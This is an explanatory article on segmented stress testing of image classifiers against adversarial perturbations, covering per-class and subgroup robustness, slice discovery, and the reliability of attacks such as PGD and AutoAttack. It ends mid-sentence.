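# Segmented stress testing: finding the classes and features most vulnerable to adversarial perturbation

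## What a robustness average can hide

Segmented stress testing measures how well a machine-learning model withstands deliberate interference with its inputs. The tester divides the test data into segments by class, by an attribute of the people or objects in the data, or by some other stated rule, then attacks the inputs in every segment and reports a separate result for each. Researchers studying adversarial robustness more often attack the whole test set and report one average. Two models with the same average can fail on very different segments, and when deciding whether a model is fit for use, which segments it fails on can matter as much as how often it fails.

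### Perturbations and the limits on them

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an input that an attacker chooses in order to make the model fail, and that stays within a stated limit. The standard illustration comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They altered a photograph so slightly that a viewer cannot see the difference, and GoogLeNet, an image classifier of the time, changed its answer from "panda" to "gibbon", in the labels that the review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) gives for the picture. To find the change, they computed how the model's error responds to each pixel value and then moved every value by the same small amount in the harmful direction:

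$$\eta = \epsilon \,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y))$$

Here $x$ is the image, $y$ its correct label, $\theta$ the model's parameters and $J$ the loss that training minimises. The step $\epsilon$ was 0.007, about the smallest difference an 8-bit image file can record. Such a small step works because its effects add up across pixels. In a model that simply sums $n$ weighted inputs, with weights of average size $m$, the perturbation shifts the output by $\epsilon m n$. This shift grows with the number of pixels, even though no pixel changes by more than $\epsilon$. The effects of random noise of the same size mostly cancel out.

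A threat model specifies what the attacker wants, knows and may change. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) separates untargeted attacks, which succeed with any wrong label, from targeted attacks, which succeed only if the model gives the label the attacker chose in advance. A white-box attacker has the complete model and can compute its gradients, whereas a black-box attacker lacks that access and has to work in other ways, for instance by submitting inputs and observing the outputs. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) points out that robustness claims made without a threat model are often either impossible or trivially easy to refute. Success rates also can't be compared across threat models. For example, the survey *Physical AI* (2026) notes that success rates for a backdoor planted during training and for a patch that merely degrades performance measure different risks.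 All segments of a test therefore have to face the same threat model, because otherwise the differences between them may come from the attacks.

The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest change that the threat model allows, measured as a distance between the original and perturbed images. The ℓ∞ distance is the largest change to any single pixel value, and the ℓ2 distance is the Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Pixel values run from 0 to 1. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), the paper behind a public ranking of robust image classifiers, uses budgets of 8/255 for ℓ∞ and 0.5 for ℓ2 on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. For the larger photographs of ImageNet, it uses 4/255 for ℓ∞. These budgets are small enough that the true label should stay the same.

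These budgets allow quite different attacks. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values (32 × 32 pixels in three colours). An ℓ∞ attacker can change every value by 8/255, which gives an ℓ2 length of about 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 budget of 0.5. An ℓ2 attacker can change a single value by 0.5, half its range, or change every value by about 2.3/255.

### Accuracy under attack

Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed inputs that the model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share of all inputs that it still classifies correctly after the attack, so an input it already got wrong counts as a failure. The attack success rate excludes those inputs and measures the share of the rest on which the attack works.

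Croce and colleagues' page for the RobustBench software shows a small run from which all three figures can be calculated. The model correctly classified 46 of 50 CIFAR-10 images, a clean accuracy of 92%. One attack then made it misclassify 19 of those 46, and another did the same for 1 of the remaining 27. That left 26 of the 50 images correctly classified, a robust accuracy of 52%. The attack success rate was 20 of 46, or 43%. A simpler attack on the same model and images had left a robust accuracy of 58%.

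The drop from 58% to 52% came from a better attack on the same model. Robust accuracy covers every perturbation within the budget, and nobody can try them all, so an attack gives only an upper bound. Certification gives a lower bound. An input's certified radius is a distance within which the prediction is proven not to change, though some proofs hold only with high probability. If the radius is 0.3 and the budget is 0.5, the proof does not cover the whole budget, and the tester cannot count that input as secure. According to Croce and colleagues, certified figures often fall well below the true robustness, especially when the model was not trained for certification. One small network on the RobustBench leaderboard is an exception. Its accuracy under attack is 32.64% and its certified accuracy is 32.24%, so its true robust accuracy lies between the two. Its clean accuracy is only 44.73%.

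An ordinarily trained model has almost no robustness. The one on the same leaderboard has 94.78% clean accuracy and 0.0% robust accuracy. The usual remedy is adversarial training, which perturbs the training inputs against the current model and fits the model to the perturbed versions. When Goodfellow and colleagues did this with their one-step attack on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the error rate on adversarial inputs fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) introduced the formulation that most later work builds on, in which an inner step searches for the most damaging perturbation and an outer step adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss at that point. The model from that paper has 44.04% robust accuracy on the leaderboard, and the top entry has 73.71%. Because the loss is an average over the training data, the basic procedure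 doesn't ensure that the gains are spread evenly over the classes.

### The average as a weighted mean

Suppose that a test set of $N$ inputs divides into $K$ segments that do not overlap, with $n_k$ inputs in segment $k$ and robust accuracy $R_k$ there. The overall robust accuracy is then

$$R = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{N} R_k$$

A model tested on ten classes of equal size might have a robust accuracy of 53% on nine of them and 23% on the tenth. Its average is (9 × 53 + 23) / 10 = 50%, the same as for a model with 50% on every class. The weak class is 30 points below the others but lowers the average by only 3 points.

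The more classes a benchmark has, the less each one affects the average. The usual ImageNet benchmark has 1,000 classes, so robust accuracy on one class could fall from 53% to zero while the average dropped by about 0.05 points. CIFAR-10 has 10 classes, and the top two entries on its RobustBench leaderboard are 0.61 points apart. A loss of about 6 points on a single class could account for that gap.

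With ten equally sized classes, the average can be as high as 90% even if one class is at 0%, because the other nine can be at 100%. The leading model's average of 73.71% would be possible with one class at 0% if the other nine averaged 81.9%. There is no reason to think that the model is this uneven, but readers can't rule it out from the published average.

The identity holds for any quantity that has a value for each input. *GF-Score* (Shah, Visavadiya and Padala, 2026) applies it to a certified score, which averages a lower bound on the ℓ2 perturbation needed to change each prediction. The paper splits the score by class for 22 models and recovers the overall figure with zero numerical error, which mainly checks the code, since the identity guarantees the result. Attack success rates combine in the same way, but they count only inputs that the model classified correctly before the attack,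 so a class with lower clean accuracy than the others gets less weight. If the weak class in the example has a clean accuracy of 70% and the others 90%, it supplies 70 of every 880 correct inputs, so its weight is 8% instead of 10%.

### Who chooses the target

Whether the 23% deserves more attention than its weight of one tenth depends on who picks the inputs. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) treats this as part of the definition of the problem: either the attacker selects the starting point, or the attacker has to work with a random draw from the data. Write $q_k$ for the share of attacks that fall on class $k$ and $c_k$ for the cost of a failure there. The expected cost per attack is

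$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} q_k \, c_k \, (1 - R_k)$$

An attacker who can choose which class to attack will target only the weakest one. In the example, the model then fails on 77% of attacked inputs, compared with 50% on average. Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2021) warn of this case in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness*, one of the first class-by-class studies, and point out the danger if the vulnerable class is "human" in an autonomous driving system.

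Some attackers' goals determine which class they target, so they don't search for a weakness. The lecture *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) describes an intruder who tries to get past a face-recognition system into a secure facility. Presumably the system has to mistake the intruder for someone with access, since other wrong identities would not help. The tester therefore needs the result for that particular confusion, which only a breakdown can supply, rather than the average or the worst-class figure.

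The average is the right figure when the attacker cannot choose which classes to attack, the test set has the same mix of classes as the inputs in use, and every failure does equal harm. An attacker who tampers with every picture passing through a network, whatever it shows, comes close to this case. Optimising for the worst class could then do harm, by giving up several points on nine classes to gain a few on one. If failures in some classes do more harm than in others, the average is no longer the right figure, even though the attacker still cannot choose. When all failures are equally harmful, the weak class in the example accounts for 15% of the expected harm. If a failure there is ten times as harmful as elsewhere, its share rises to 65%.

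### Stress tests and leaderboards

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) uses "stress test" for an evaluation that probes a model with specifically designed inputs, and describes three types. A stratified evaluation takes a feature $A$, splits the test set $\mathcal{D}'$ into strata $\mathcal{D}'_a = \{(x_i, y_i) : A_i = a\}$ and compares the same measure across them. A shifted evaluation uses test data that differ from the training data in some specific way, such as added noise. A contrastive evaluation compares the model's outputs on an input and on modified versions of it. Segmented adversarial testing is a stratified evaluation with robust accuracy as the measure. Like a contrastive evaluation, it also compares outputs before and after a modification, but it uses an attack to search for the modification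 instead of applying one from a list.

D'Amour and colleagues also found that models from the same training pipeline with equal held-out performance could behave differently under stress tests when they differed only in an arbitrary choice such as the random seed. The finding concerns ordinary held-out performance, so it does not establish whether models with equal robust accuracy would differ by class in the same way. It is still a good reason to test the exact model that will be deployed rather than another from the same pipeline.

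Public rankings do little to show which classes are most vulnerable. The RobustBench leaderboard for CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞ perturbations lists 99 models, the newest from 2024. It gives clean accuracy, robust accuracy under AutoAttack (a standard sequence of four attacks), the lowest robust accuracy found by any evaluation, and details such as architecture and extra training data. It has no column for classes, and Shah and colleagues also mark RobustBench as lacking class-level results in their comparison of methods. The project distributes many of the models, so anyone can run the attacks on them and sort the results by class. For common image corruptions, such as fog, RobustBench does publish a breakdown by type and severity.

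Croce and colleagues analysed robust accuracy by class and found that it varied widely. Shah and colleagues later computed certified scores, and "cat" was the weakest class in 76% of the 17 CIFAR-10 models. In Croce and colleagues' analysis, "deer" lost a great deal of accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks but not under ℓ2 attacks, so even a class-level column would hold only for its own threat model. The choice of distance can hide as much as the choice of segment. In *AUTO-ART*, Talluri (2026) reports a gap of 23.5 points between average and worst-case robustness when the evaluation covers several kinds of perturbation, though this is a preprint by an independent researcher and weak evidence by itself.

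A tester who wants class-level figures therefore has to produce them. The tester first chooses the segments, attacks each with comparable strength and measures the gaps between them. If a segment looks weak, the tester has to check that the weakness is not due to a small sample before looking for the cause. After a repair, the tester has to rerun the whole attack on every segment, including those that were strong before.

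## Choosing the segments to test

A segmented test can find a weakness only if its segments separate the inputs on which the model is vulnerable from the rest. The tester can divide the data by class label, by attributes recorded for each input, by combinations of those attributes, or into groups that an algorithm finds.

Class labels require no extra labeling, because a classifier's test set already has them. Results for each class can also guide training. If a model is weak on "cat", the developer can collect more cat images or give them more weight. Having a person check every "cat" answer would not help, though, because a successful attack on a cat image makes the model answer something else. For a language model, the tester can similarly divide the prompts by hazard category, such as violent crime.

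Segmenting by class misses weaknesses that affect only part of a class. If a model resists attacks on daytime images of pedestrians but not on nighttime ones, the robustness figure for "pedestrian" combines the two results. The images in a class can also be less varied than its name suggests. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset* (Kisel, Volkov et al., 2024) reports that in ImageNet's validation set, all the "canoe" images show kayaks and 34 of the 50 "planetarium" images show the same building in Buenos Aires. A robustness figure for "planetarium" computed on that set therefore mostly measures how well the model resists attacks on images of one building.

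### Near-duplicate classes

An untargeted attack is easier when another label is very close to the right one. ImageNet has a few pairs of classes that are practically the same. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) lists "sunglasses" and "sunglass", "laptop" and "notebook", and "projectile, missile" and "missile". Kisel and colleagues ran OpenCLIP, a model that matches images to text, on the laptop pair without any attack. It labelled 35.8% of the "laptop" images as laptops and 44.6% as notebooks. An attacker can swap those two labels with very little effort, so "laptop" will probably look like a weak class even though the swap does no harm.

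Ozbulak, Van Messem and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet*, measured how common such confusions are. Using seven models and two attacks, they collected 289,244 perturbed images that fooled a model other than the one used to make them. In 71% of cases, the wrong label was among the fooled model's top five predictions for the unperturbed image. Of the perturbed canine images, 84.6% were classified as another canine. ImageNet has 130 canine classes, so a wrong label picked at random would be another canine only 13% of the time. Of the perturbed images of hoofed mammals, which have 17 classes, 44.3% were classified as another hoofed mammal.

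If confusions within each group didn't count as failures, most of the successful attacks on dogs would disappear, but fewer than half of those on hoofed mammals would. The two groups' order in the vulnerability ranking could therefore change even if the model stayed the same. Ozbulak and colleagues ask whether mistaking one brown dog breed for another should count as much as misreading a road sign. That depends on the attacker's goal, since confusing breeds does matter in an app that identifies them.

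A tester who merges classes has to run the attack again. Let $z_j$ be the model's score for class $j$, $y$ the correct class and $G$ the merged group that contains it. The ordinary attack and the attack on merged classes succeed, respectively, when

$$\max_{j \neq y} z_j > z_y \qquad \text{and} \qquad \max_{j \notin G} z_j > \max_{j \in G} z_j$$

An attack built for the first condition often stops at the nearest wrong class, which may be inside $G$. Rescoring its results with the merged labels tends to overstate robustness, because attacks that stop inside $G$ are counted as failures, although an attack aimed at the second condition might have succeeded on the same images within the same budget.

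Merging can also hide a weak class. If the tester merges the class with 23% robust accuracy from the earlier example and two classes with 53%, the merged figure is 43%, even before the tester stops counting confusions among the three as errors. Kisel and colleagues suggest either merging "laptop" and "notebook" or not penalising swaps between them. The second option is usually better for a segmented test, because the tester can ignore harmless confusions and still report each class separately.

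### Recorded attributes

Attributes such as sex, age, skin tone, lighting and camera can reveal differences within a class. *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (Barocas, Guo and colleagues, 2021) discusses how to choose attributes for tests that report a system's performance for each group of people. It distinguishes social constructs, such as race and gender, from observable properties, such as skin tone and hairstyle. Results by race or gender show whether a system fails people who are already at a disadvantage, and face datasets with race labels let testers check robustness to attack in the same way. But someone has to assign people to these groups, and guessing a person's gender or race from a photograph can be inaccurate and raises ethical problems. Observable properties avoid some of these difficulties, though testers still have to define them, for example by deciding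 what counts as short hair.

An operator's options for dealing with a vulnerability depend on the attribute that defines the segment. If a model is vulnerable in dim light or with one type of camera, an operator can add lighting or replace the camera. If it is vulnerable for older people, the operator might have staff check those cases, collect more data, or decide against using the system.

The main limitation is that a tester can't divide the data by an attribute nobody recorded. Such gaps are common even in medicine. According to a review cited in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, 2026), fewer than 4% of the medical AI devices approved by the US Food and Drug Administration come with information on race or ethnicity, and fewer than 19% report on age subgroups.

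A recorded attribute can also stand in for another one. In an example from Barocas and colleagues, the photographs of people with glasses are exactly the badly lit ones. No analysis of those photographs can show whether the glasses or the lighting causes the errors. The tester could hold lighting constant, but a test in good light would miss a weakness that appears only in bad light. Barocas and colleagues point out that poor lighting harms face detection more for people with darker skin than for those with lighter skin. Testing each group under a range of lighting conditions gives the clearest answer, but it requires more data, as well as labels for the lighting.

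### Combinations of attributes

Testing one attribute at a time can hide a weakness that affects only people with a particular combination of attributes. The best-known example is the Gender Shades study of three commercial systems that classify faces by gender. Barocas and colleagues report that error rates were higher for women with darker skin than for women overall or people with darker skin overall. Women with darker skin made up only 7.4% of one existing face dataset and 4.4% of another, so the researchers built a new one from the official photographs of members of six parliaments.

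The number of segments grows quickly as the tester crosses attributes. Five attributes with two values each give $2^5 = 32$ cells. If the cells are equal in size, a test set of 10,000 inputs has about 312 per cell, or about 31 if the cells are also split by ten classes. Real cells are rarely equal. If the rarer value of each attribute occurs in 20% of inputs and the attributes are independent, the most common combination has about 3,277 inputs and the rarest has about three, so one successful attack in the rarest cell lowers its robust accuracy by about 33 points.

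Barocas and colleagues recommend reporting both the combinations and the broader groups. In this example, each of the five attributes can take either value or be left open, which gives $3^5 - 1 = 242$ groups, excluding the whole test set. With so many comparisons, some groups will look weak by chance, so it is usually better to cross only two or three attributes that someone has a reason to suspect.

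Krishnamurthy Ramanaik, Roy and Ntoutsi (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness of Variational Autoencoders across Intersectional Subgroups*, tested attacks on subgroups defined by both age and sex. A variational autoencoder compresses an image into a short code and then reconstructs it. It doesn't predict a class label, so they measured the damage as the distance between the reconstructions of the original and perturbed images. They used CelebA, a set of 202,599 celebrity photographs labelled young or old and male or female, and drew 60 training images at random from each of the four subgroups. For each image, they used a white-box attack to search for the perturbation within a fixed ℓ∞ limit that moved the code furthest. The perturbations were large enough to see because autoencoders resist attacks better than classifiers do.

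Group size alone does not explain which groups are most vulnerable. Images of old people suffered more damage than images of young people, and CelebA has far fewer of them, which would fit the idea that small groups are weak because the model has seen few examples. But images of women suffered more than images of men, although the dataset has more women. Old women, the smallest subgroup, were the least robust. Raising β, a training setting that controls how strongly the codes must follow a standard distribution, from 1 to 5 made all four subgroups more robust, but old women remained the least robust.

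The ranking of subgroups depends on how damage is measured. Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues also gave the reconstructions to separate classifiers for age and sex. With β at 5, the attack lowered the age classifier's accuracy on old women from 90% to 77%, and by at most about 3 points on any other subgroup. The sex classifier's accuracy fell most on old men, from 98% to 82%. The study is small, and these falls amount to eight and ten images out of 60. All the images also came from the training data, where the researchers expected the model to be most robust, so the results may not hold for new faces.

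### Groups found by an algorithm

When nobody has recorded the attribute that matters, a slice discovery algorithm can look for groups of similar inputs on which the model fails. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) introduced a widely used method. It turns each image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that images with similar content have similar embeddings. It then clusters the images by their embeddings, correct labels and the model's predictions, so that images in a cluster tend to look alike and the model tends to get them wrong in the same way. The tester ranks the clusters by error rate and inspects the worst. Because the embedding model also handles text, Domino can propose a description of each cluster.

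Bissoto and colleagues use a simplified version that doesn't need correct labels to form the groups. The weight with which group $j$ claims image $i$ is proportional to

$$P(S_j)\; P(z_i \mid S_j)\; P(\hat{y}_i \mid S_j)^{\gamma}$$

where $P(S_j)$ reflects the size of the group, $z_i$ is the embedding and $\hat{y}_i$ is the model's prediction. With γ at zero, the groups depend only on what the images look like. As γ rises, the model's own output matters more.

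These methods look for ordinary errors, but a tester could adapt them by replacing the prediction on the clean image with the result of the attack. The embeddings should still come from the unperturbed images, or the clusters may reflect the perturbations instead of the content. The attack results also need to vary between inputs so that the algorithm can rank them. If the model fails on every input at the usual perturbation budget, the tester could use a smaller budget or measure the smallest perturbation that succeeds on each input.

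Slice discovery misses many weaknesses. Eyuboglu and colleagues built 1,235 test cases, each with a known weak group, such as one that was rare in training or had many wrong labels. Domino found 36% of these groups, and earlier methods found at most 23%. The score depends only on whether the ten images most typical of a cluster belong to the known group, so a method can score well without finding the whole group. *CB-SLICE* (2026), which compares a newer method with Domino, also measures the share of the known group that ends up in the matching cluster.

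A cluster is also hard to use until someone can say what its members have in common. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people can do this correctly. Fifteen computer science students looked at groups of 20 images from an object-detection dataset and described where the model did badly. Of the 60 groups, 20 came from Domino, 20 from another algorithm called PlaneSpot and 20 from a random draw of misclassified images. Three students saw each group, which gave 180 descriptions. The researchers collected up to 40 images that matched each description and measured the model's accuracy on them. They counted a description as correct if accuracy was at least 20 points below the average for that type of object.

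Among the 136 descriptions with enough matching images, 73% of those for Domino were correct, compared with 49% for PlaneSpot and 35% for the random errors. Only the difference between Domino and the random errors was statistically significant. All three students gave the same description, such as "broccoli on pizza", for just 25% of the groups that the algorithms found.

Descriptions that fitted more of the images were also no more likely to be correct. Among those that matched at least 15 of the 20 images, 60% were correct, compared with 61% of all descriptions of groups from the two algorithms. Johnson and colleagues suggest that the algorithms pick out the failures within a larger group and leave out its successes. For example, a cluster might contain only the snowy-road photographs on which the model failed, even if the model does well on most snowy roads.

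In recent work on chest X-rays, Bissoto and colleagues looked for groups in the results of a model that detects an enlarged heart. Accuracy varied more across the 15 groups they found (0.61 to 0.92) than across groups based on recorded attributes (0.80 to 0.94). In one group, associated with men with a high body mass index, the model detected only 10% of the enlarged hearts, so a hospital could send such patients' images to a specialist. Another group contained many patients with pacemakers. Retraining with that group's labels raised balanced accuracy on pacemaker cases from 70.0% to 73.2%, though only 200 test images had pacemaker annotations.

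The discovered groups aren't always more useful, despite their wider range. The worst one consisted mainly of images that the model had labelled as positive, and none of the recorded attributes explained it. Because the algorithm used the model's predictions to form the groups, it could easily put many false positives in the same group. The groups also changed with the embedding. The embedding trained on biomedical data produced four groups linked to lung disease, and the general one produced none. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) makes the related criticism that groups found this way can be hard to interpret clinically. A hospital can still have specialists review a group that nobody can explain, but it is harder to know what new data to collect.

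In *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*, Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026) divide the training images by whether the model classifies them correctly, then train separate parts of the model on the easy and hard ones. This works when a model relies on a shortcut. In one of their datasets, 95% of the birds appear against the expected background, land or water. If the model follows the background 98% of the time, birds on the unexpected background make up 5% of the images but about 72% of the errors. In the experiments, 82% of the land birds on water ended up among the hard images. The experiments did not include adversarial attacks, which may succeed for reasons unrelated to a shortcut.

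### Why discovered segments need fresh data

Barocas and colleagues distinguish confirmatory evaluations, which test a hypothesis stated beforehand, from exploratory ones, which can suggest a hypothesis but can't provide conclusive evidence for it. A segment fixed in advance can be part of either, but one found by looking at failures is exploratory until the tester measures it on inputs that weren't used to find it.

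This is because a search for failures also picks up segments that scored badly by chance. Suppose that each of the 32 cells in the earlier example has 312 inputs and a true robust accuracy of 50%. The worst cell in the test will still score about 44% on average, but the same cell will average 50% on new data. This happens even when the cells are fixed in advance, if the tester looks only at the worst one. An algorithm that draws its own boundaries around the failures has far more groupings to choose from, so it can exaggerate the gap much more.

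Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, measured this effect on the errors of a language model. They shuffled the errors among the test questions so that no real pattern remained, then searched for properties that seemed to go with errors. With 115 questions and 41 candidate properties, the search found at least one false pattern in 23.0% of runs. When a pattern also had to reappear in a separate set of questions, with a difference of at least 10 points, the rate fell to 8.5%. In the paper's experiment on questions with a known source of difficulty, the largest real gap was 67 points in the questions used to find it and 48 points in the others.

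Researchers usually find the groups on one part of the data, freeze the rule that defines them, and apply it to the rest. Eyuboglu et al. and Bissoto et al. both fit their groups on validation data and measure them on test data. For a robustness test, the tester would then attack every input that the rule puts in the group, including those that look easy to defend. If someone replaces the algorithm's rule with a description in words, such as "snowy roads", that description is a new rule and has to be checked separately.

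Splitting the data makes small groups harder to test. For their largest set of candidate properties, Repantis and colleagues had 55 questions for the search and 60 for the check, and simulations showed that they would confirm a real difference of 15 points only 3.8% of the time. If a tester splits 10,000 inputs in half, a group that makes up 1% of the data will have about 50 inputs left for measurement.

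## Attacking every segment with comparable strength

An attack gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy, and the bound can be closer to the truth in one segment than in another. Suppose that all ten classes of a test set have a true robust accuracy of 40%, and that the attack succeeds on every vulnerable image except in one class, where it misses half of them. That class will score 70%, because the attack succeeds on 30% of its images instead of 60%. The average rises by only 3 points, which is easy to overlook, but the class-by-class results show a false gap of 30 points. A segmented test therefore needs a more reliable attack than a test that reports only the average.

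### Projected gradient descent and AutoAttack

Most white-box attacks on image classifiers are versions of projected gradient descent (PGD). The one-step attack of Goodfellow and colleagues moves every pixel value once. PGD takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. Under an ℓ∞ limit, the step from image $x^{(k)}$ to the next is

$$x^{(k+1)} = P\left(x^{(k)} + \eta \,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L(x^{(k)}, y)\right)$$

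where $L$ is the loss, $y$ the correct class and $\eta$ the step size. The projection $P$ takes any pixel value that has moved too far and puts it back at the nearest value that the budget allows. The attack often begins at a random point within the budget, and the tester can repeat it from other starting points. With a budget of 8/255 and steps of 2/255, a pixel value can reach the limit in four steps. The remaining steps let it turn back if the gradient changes direction.

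In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) traced many of PGD's failures to its fixed step size and its usual loss function. With a fixed step size, the loss often levels off early, and running the attack longer doesn't help. Their version, Auto-PGD, starts with steps of 2ε and checks its progress at set points. If fewer than 75% of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving, it halves the step size and continues from the best image so far.

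The problem with the usual loss, cross-entropy, appears in its gradient:

$$\nabla_x \mathrm{CE} = (p_y - 1)\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i \neq y} p_i \nabla_x z_i$$

Here $z_i$ is the model's score for class $i$, and $p_i$ is the probability computed from the scores. When the model gives the correct class a probability of almost 1, every term is close to zero. A small gradient is harmless under ℓ∞ because PGD uses only its sign, but the attack stops moving once the computer rounds the gradient to zero. This is a form of gradient masking, in which the attacker can no longer follow the gradient to an error, although one exists. A developer can cause it by accident by multiplying all the scores by a large number, which changes none of the model's answers. One CIFAR-10 model had 79.67% robust accuracy under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, and 40.22% once Croce and Hein added other attacks.

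They therefore proposed a second loss, the difference of logits ratio:

$$\mathrm{DLR} = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i \neq y} z_i}{z_{\pi_1} - z_{\pi_3}}$$

where $z_{\pi_1}$ and $z_{\pi_3}$ are the highest and third-highest scores. Multiplying every score by the same number changes the top and bottom of the fraction equally, so the loss stays the same.

AutoAttack combines four attacks: Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, Auto-PGD with a targeted form of the new loss, FAB and Square Attack. FAB looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the model's answer. Square Attack uses no gradients. It makes random changes to the image, submits it to the model up to 5,000 times and keeps the changes that help. An image counts as robust only if it survives all four attacks.

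Combining attacks matters because each one can fail badly on some models. One network with 93.52% clean accuracy kept 89.48% under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy but 0% under the targeted version. Another kept all of its 79.28% clean accuracy under FAB but only 20.44% under Square Attack. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic models and found that 48 had lower robust accuracy than their original papers reported, by more than 10 points in 13 cases.

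Researchers still rely on AutoAttack, as in *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), but stronger attacks exist. According to Talluri's review, a later method designed for models in which one part of the loss dominates the gradient outperformed AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models.

### Attacks that fail on one segment

Running the same attack with the same settings on every segment doesn't make it equally strong on all of them. If a model is much more confident about trucks than about cats, its gradients may vanish only on the truck images. Random starts can also succeed more often in one segment than in another. For example, if every image in two segments is vulnerable, a random start might lead to a successful perturbation 80% of the time in one and 20% of the time in the other. After five starts, measured robust accuracy would be almost zero in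 the first segment and 33% in the second.

The choice of attack can reverse which of two classes appears more vulnerable. In *Analysis and Applications of Class-wise Robustness in Adversarial Training*, Tian, Kuang and colleagues (2021) rescaled the scores that PGD uses. On one CIFAR-10 model, this reduced accuracy under attack from 47.9% to 23.0% for "deer" but only from 41.0% to 33.3% for "bird".

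*Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) describes six ways in which gradient-based attacks fail and gives an automatic test for each. The tests produce a result for each input, so a tester can average the results by segment. The table adapts five of these tests and adds two that compare attacks.

| Check | Warning sign in a segment | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient at the original image | The gradient is zero, or computing it causes an error | Use a smooth stand-in for the part of the model that blocks the gradient |
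| Loss at 100 random points very close to the image | The loss differs by 10% or more on average | Average the gradient over several random runs |
| Images along the attack's path | An earlier image fooled the model but the last one doesn't | Keep the best image instead of the last |
| Loss curve | The best loss is still improving by at least 1% of its range over the last 10 steps | Use more steps or a larger step size |
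| Additional random starts | Robust accuracy keeps falling as starts are added | Add starts until it settles |
| Gradient-free attack | It succeeds on many images that withstood the gradient-based attacks | Look for masked gradients and try another loss |
| Very large ε | Robust accuracy stays above zero | Try another loss |

The third check catches a simple programming error. Pintor and colleagues found that the PGD code in four widely used libraries returned the last image even when the attack had already found a better one. The sixth check needs some judgment. Square Attack was weaker than the best gradient-based attack on nearly all of the CIFAR-10 models that Croce and Hein tested, so a class on which it beats the gradient-based attacks is suspicious. On MNIST, though, it was the strongest attack or tied for strongest on every model.

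The large-ε check is especially useful for classes. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5, an attacker can turn any image into the same uniform grey image. The model assigns that image to only one class, so every other class must have a true robust accuracy of zero. If two classes still score above zero, the attack has failed on at least one of them. With a budget of 1, the attacker can replace the image with any other, and every class should score zero.

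Pintor and colleagues run some of their tests on a small random sample of inputs to save time. That is fine for estimating an average, but a random sample of 100 inputs has a 37% chance of missing a segment that makes up 1% of the data. In a segmented test, it is better to draw the same number of inputs from each segment.

A tester who finds a problem should repeat the attack either on all segments or on every input that triggers a warning, using the same thresholds everywhere. If only the segment that looks surprisingly robust gets more steps, its score can only fall while the others stay the same, and part of any change in the gap comes from the extra effort. Even if there are no warnings, the attack may have missed something. Pintor and colleagues point out that their tests detect known failures and can't rule out a stronger attack.

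### Robustness as a curve

Even a perfect attack can give a misleading comparison if it uses only one perturbation budget, because the weaker segment can change with the budget. Suppose half the images in segment A need a perturbation of 0.2 before the model fails and the other half need 1.0, while every image in segment B needs 0.6. Raising the budget from 0.5 to 0.8 leaves A's robust accuracy at 50% but drops B's from 100% to zero.

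A robustness curve shows the share of inputs that the model still classifies correctly at each perturbation budget. *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (2019) proposed such curves as an alternative to measuring robustness at a single budget. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (2020) shows how much the choice of budget can matter: for any two sets of budgets that don't overlap, one can construct data and two classifiers so that one classifier is more robust throughout the first set and the other is more robust throughout the second.

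This also happens with real models. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, measured the curves of 20 CIFAR-10 models. When they varied the budget under ℓ2, 17 of the models moved at least five places in the ranking. Crossings were much rarer under ℓ∞, where they found only one pair of models, on ImageNet, whose order reversed above the usual budget. They compared whole models, so we can't infer from their results how often the curves of two classes cross. But since crossings occur, a tester should at least check a few budgets on either side of the main one.

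The tester can get a curve by repeating PGD at many budgets or by using a minimum-norm attack, which looks for the smallest perturbation that fools the model on each input. The second method gives a distance for every input, and the tester can group these distances by segment without running the attack again. Each distance is only an upper bound, because a smaller perturbation may exist. Scionis and colleagues tighten the bound by running several attacks and keeping the smallest distance for each image.

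The attacks can require a lot of computation. Their largest combination uses up to 12,000 forward and backward passes through the model per image, and they tested 1,000 images for each model and norm. On ImageNet, that is about one image per class. Testing all 50 validation images in each of the 1,000 classes would take up to 600 million passes.

### Distance from the decision boundary

Nanda, Dooley and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness Through Robustness*, used these curves to compare groups of people as well as classes. A classifier's decision boundary is the set of points where its answer changes, and an input close to the boundary is easy to attack. They argue that ordinary fairness measures can miss when one group's inputs lie closer to the boundary than another's. In their toy example, two classifiers are both 100% accurate, but the first leaves 70% of one subgroup and 30% of the other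 within the attacker's reach, while the second leaves 30% of each.

Let $d_\theta(x)$ be the distance from input $x$ to the nearest boundary of a model with parameters $\theta$, and let $\hat{y}$ be the model's answer. By their definition, a model has no robustness bias if, for any two segments $P$ and $P'$ and every distance $\tau$,

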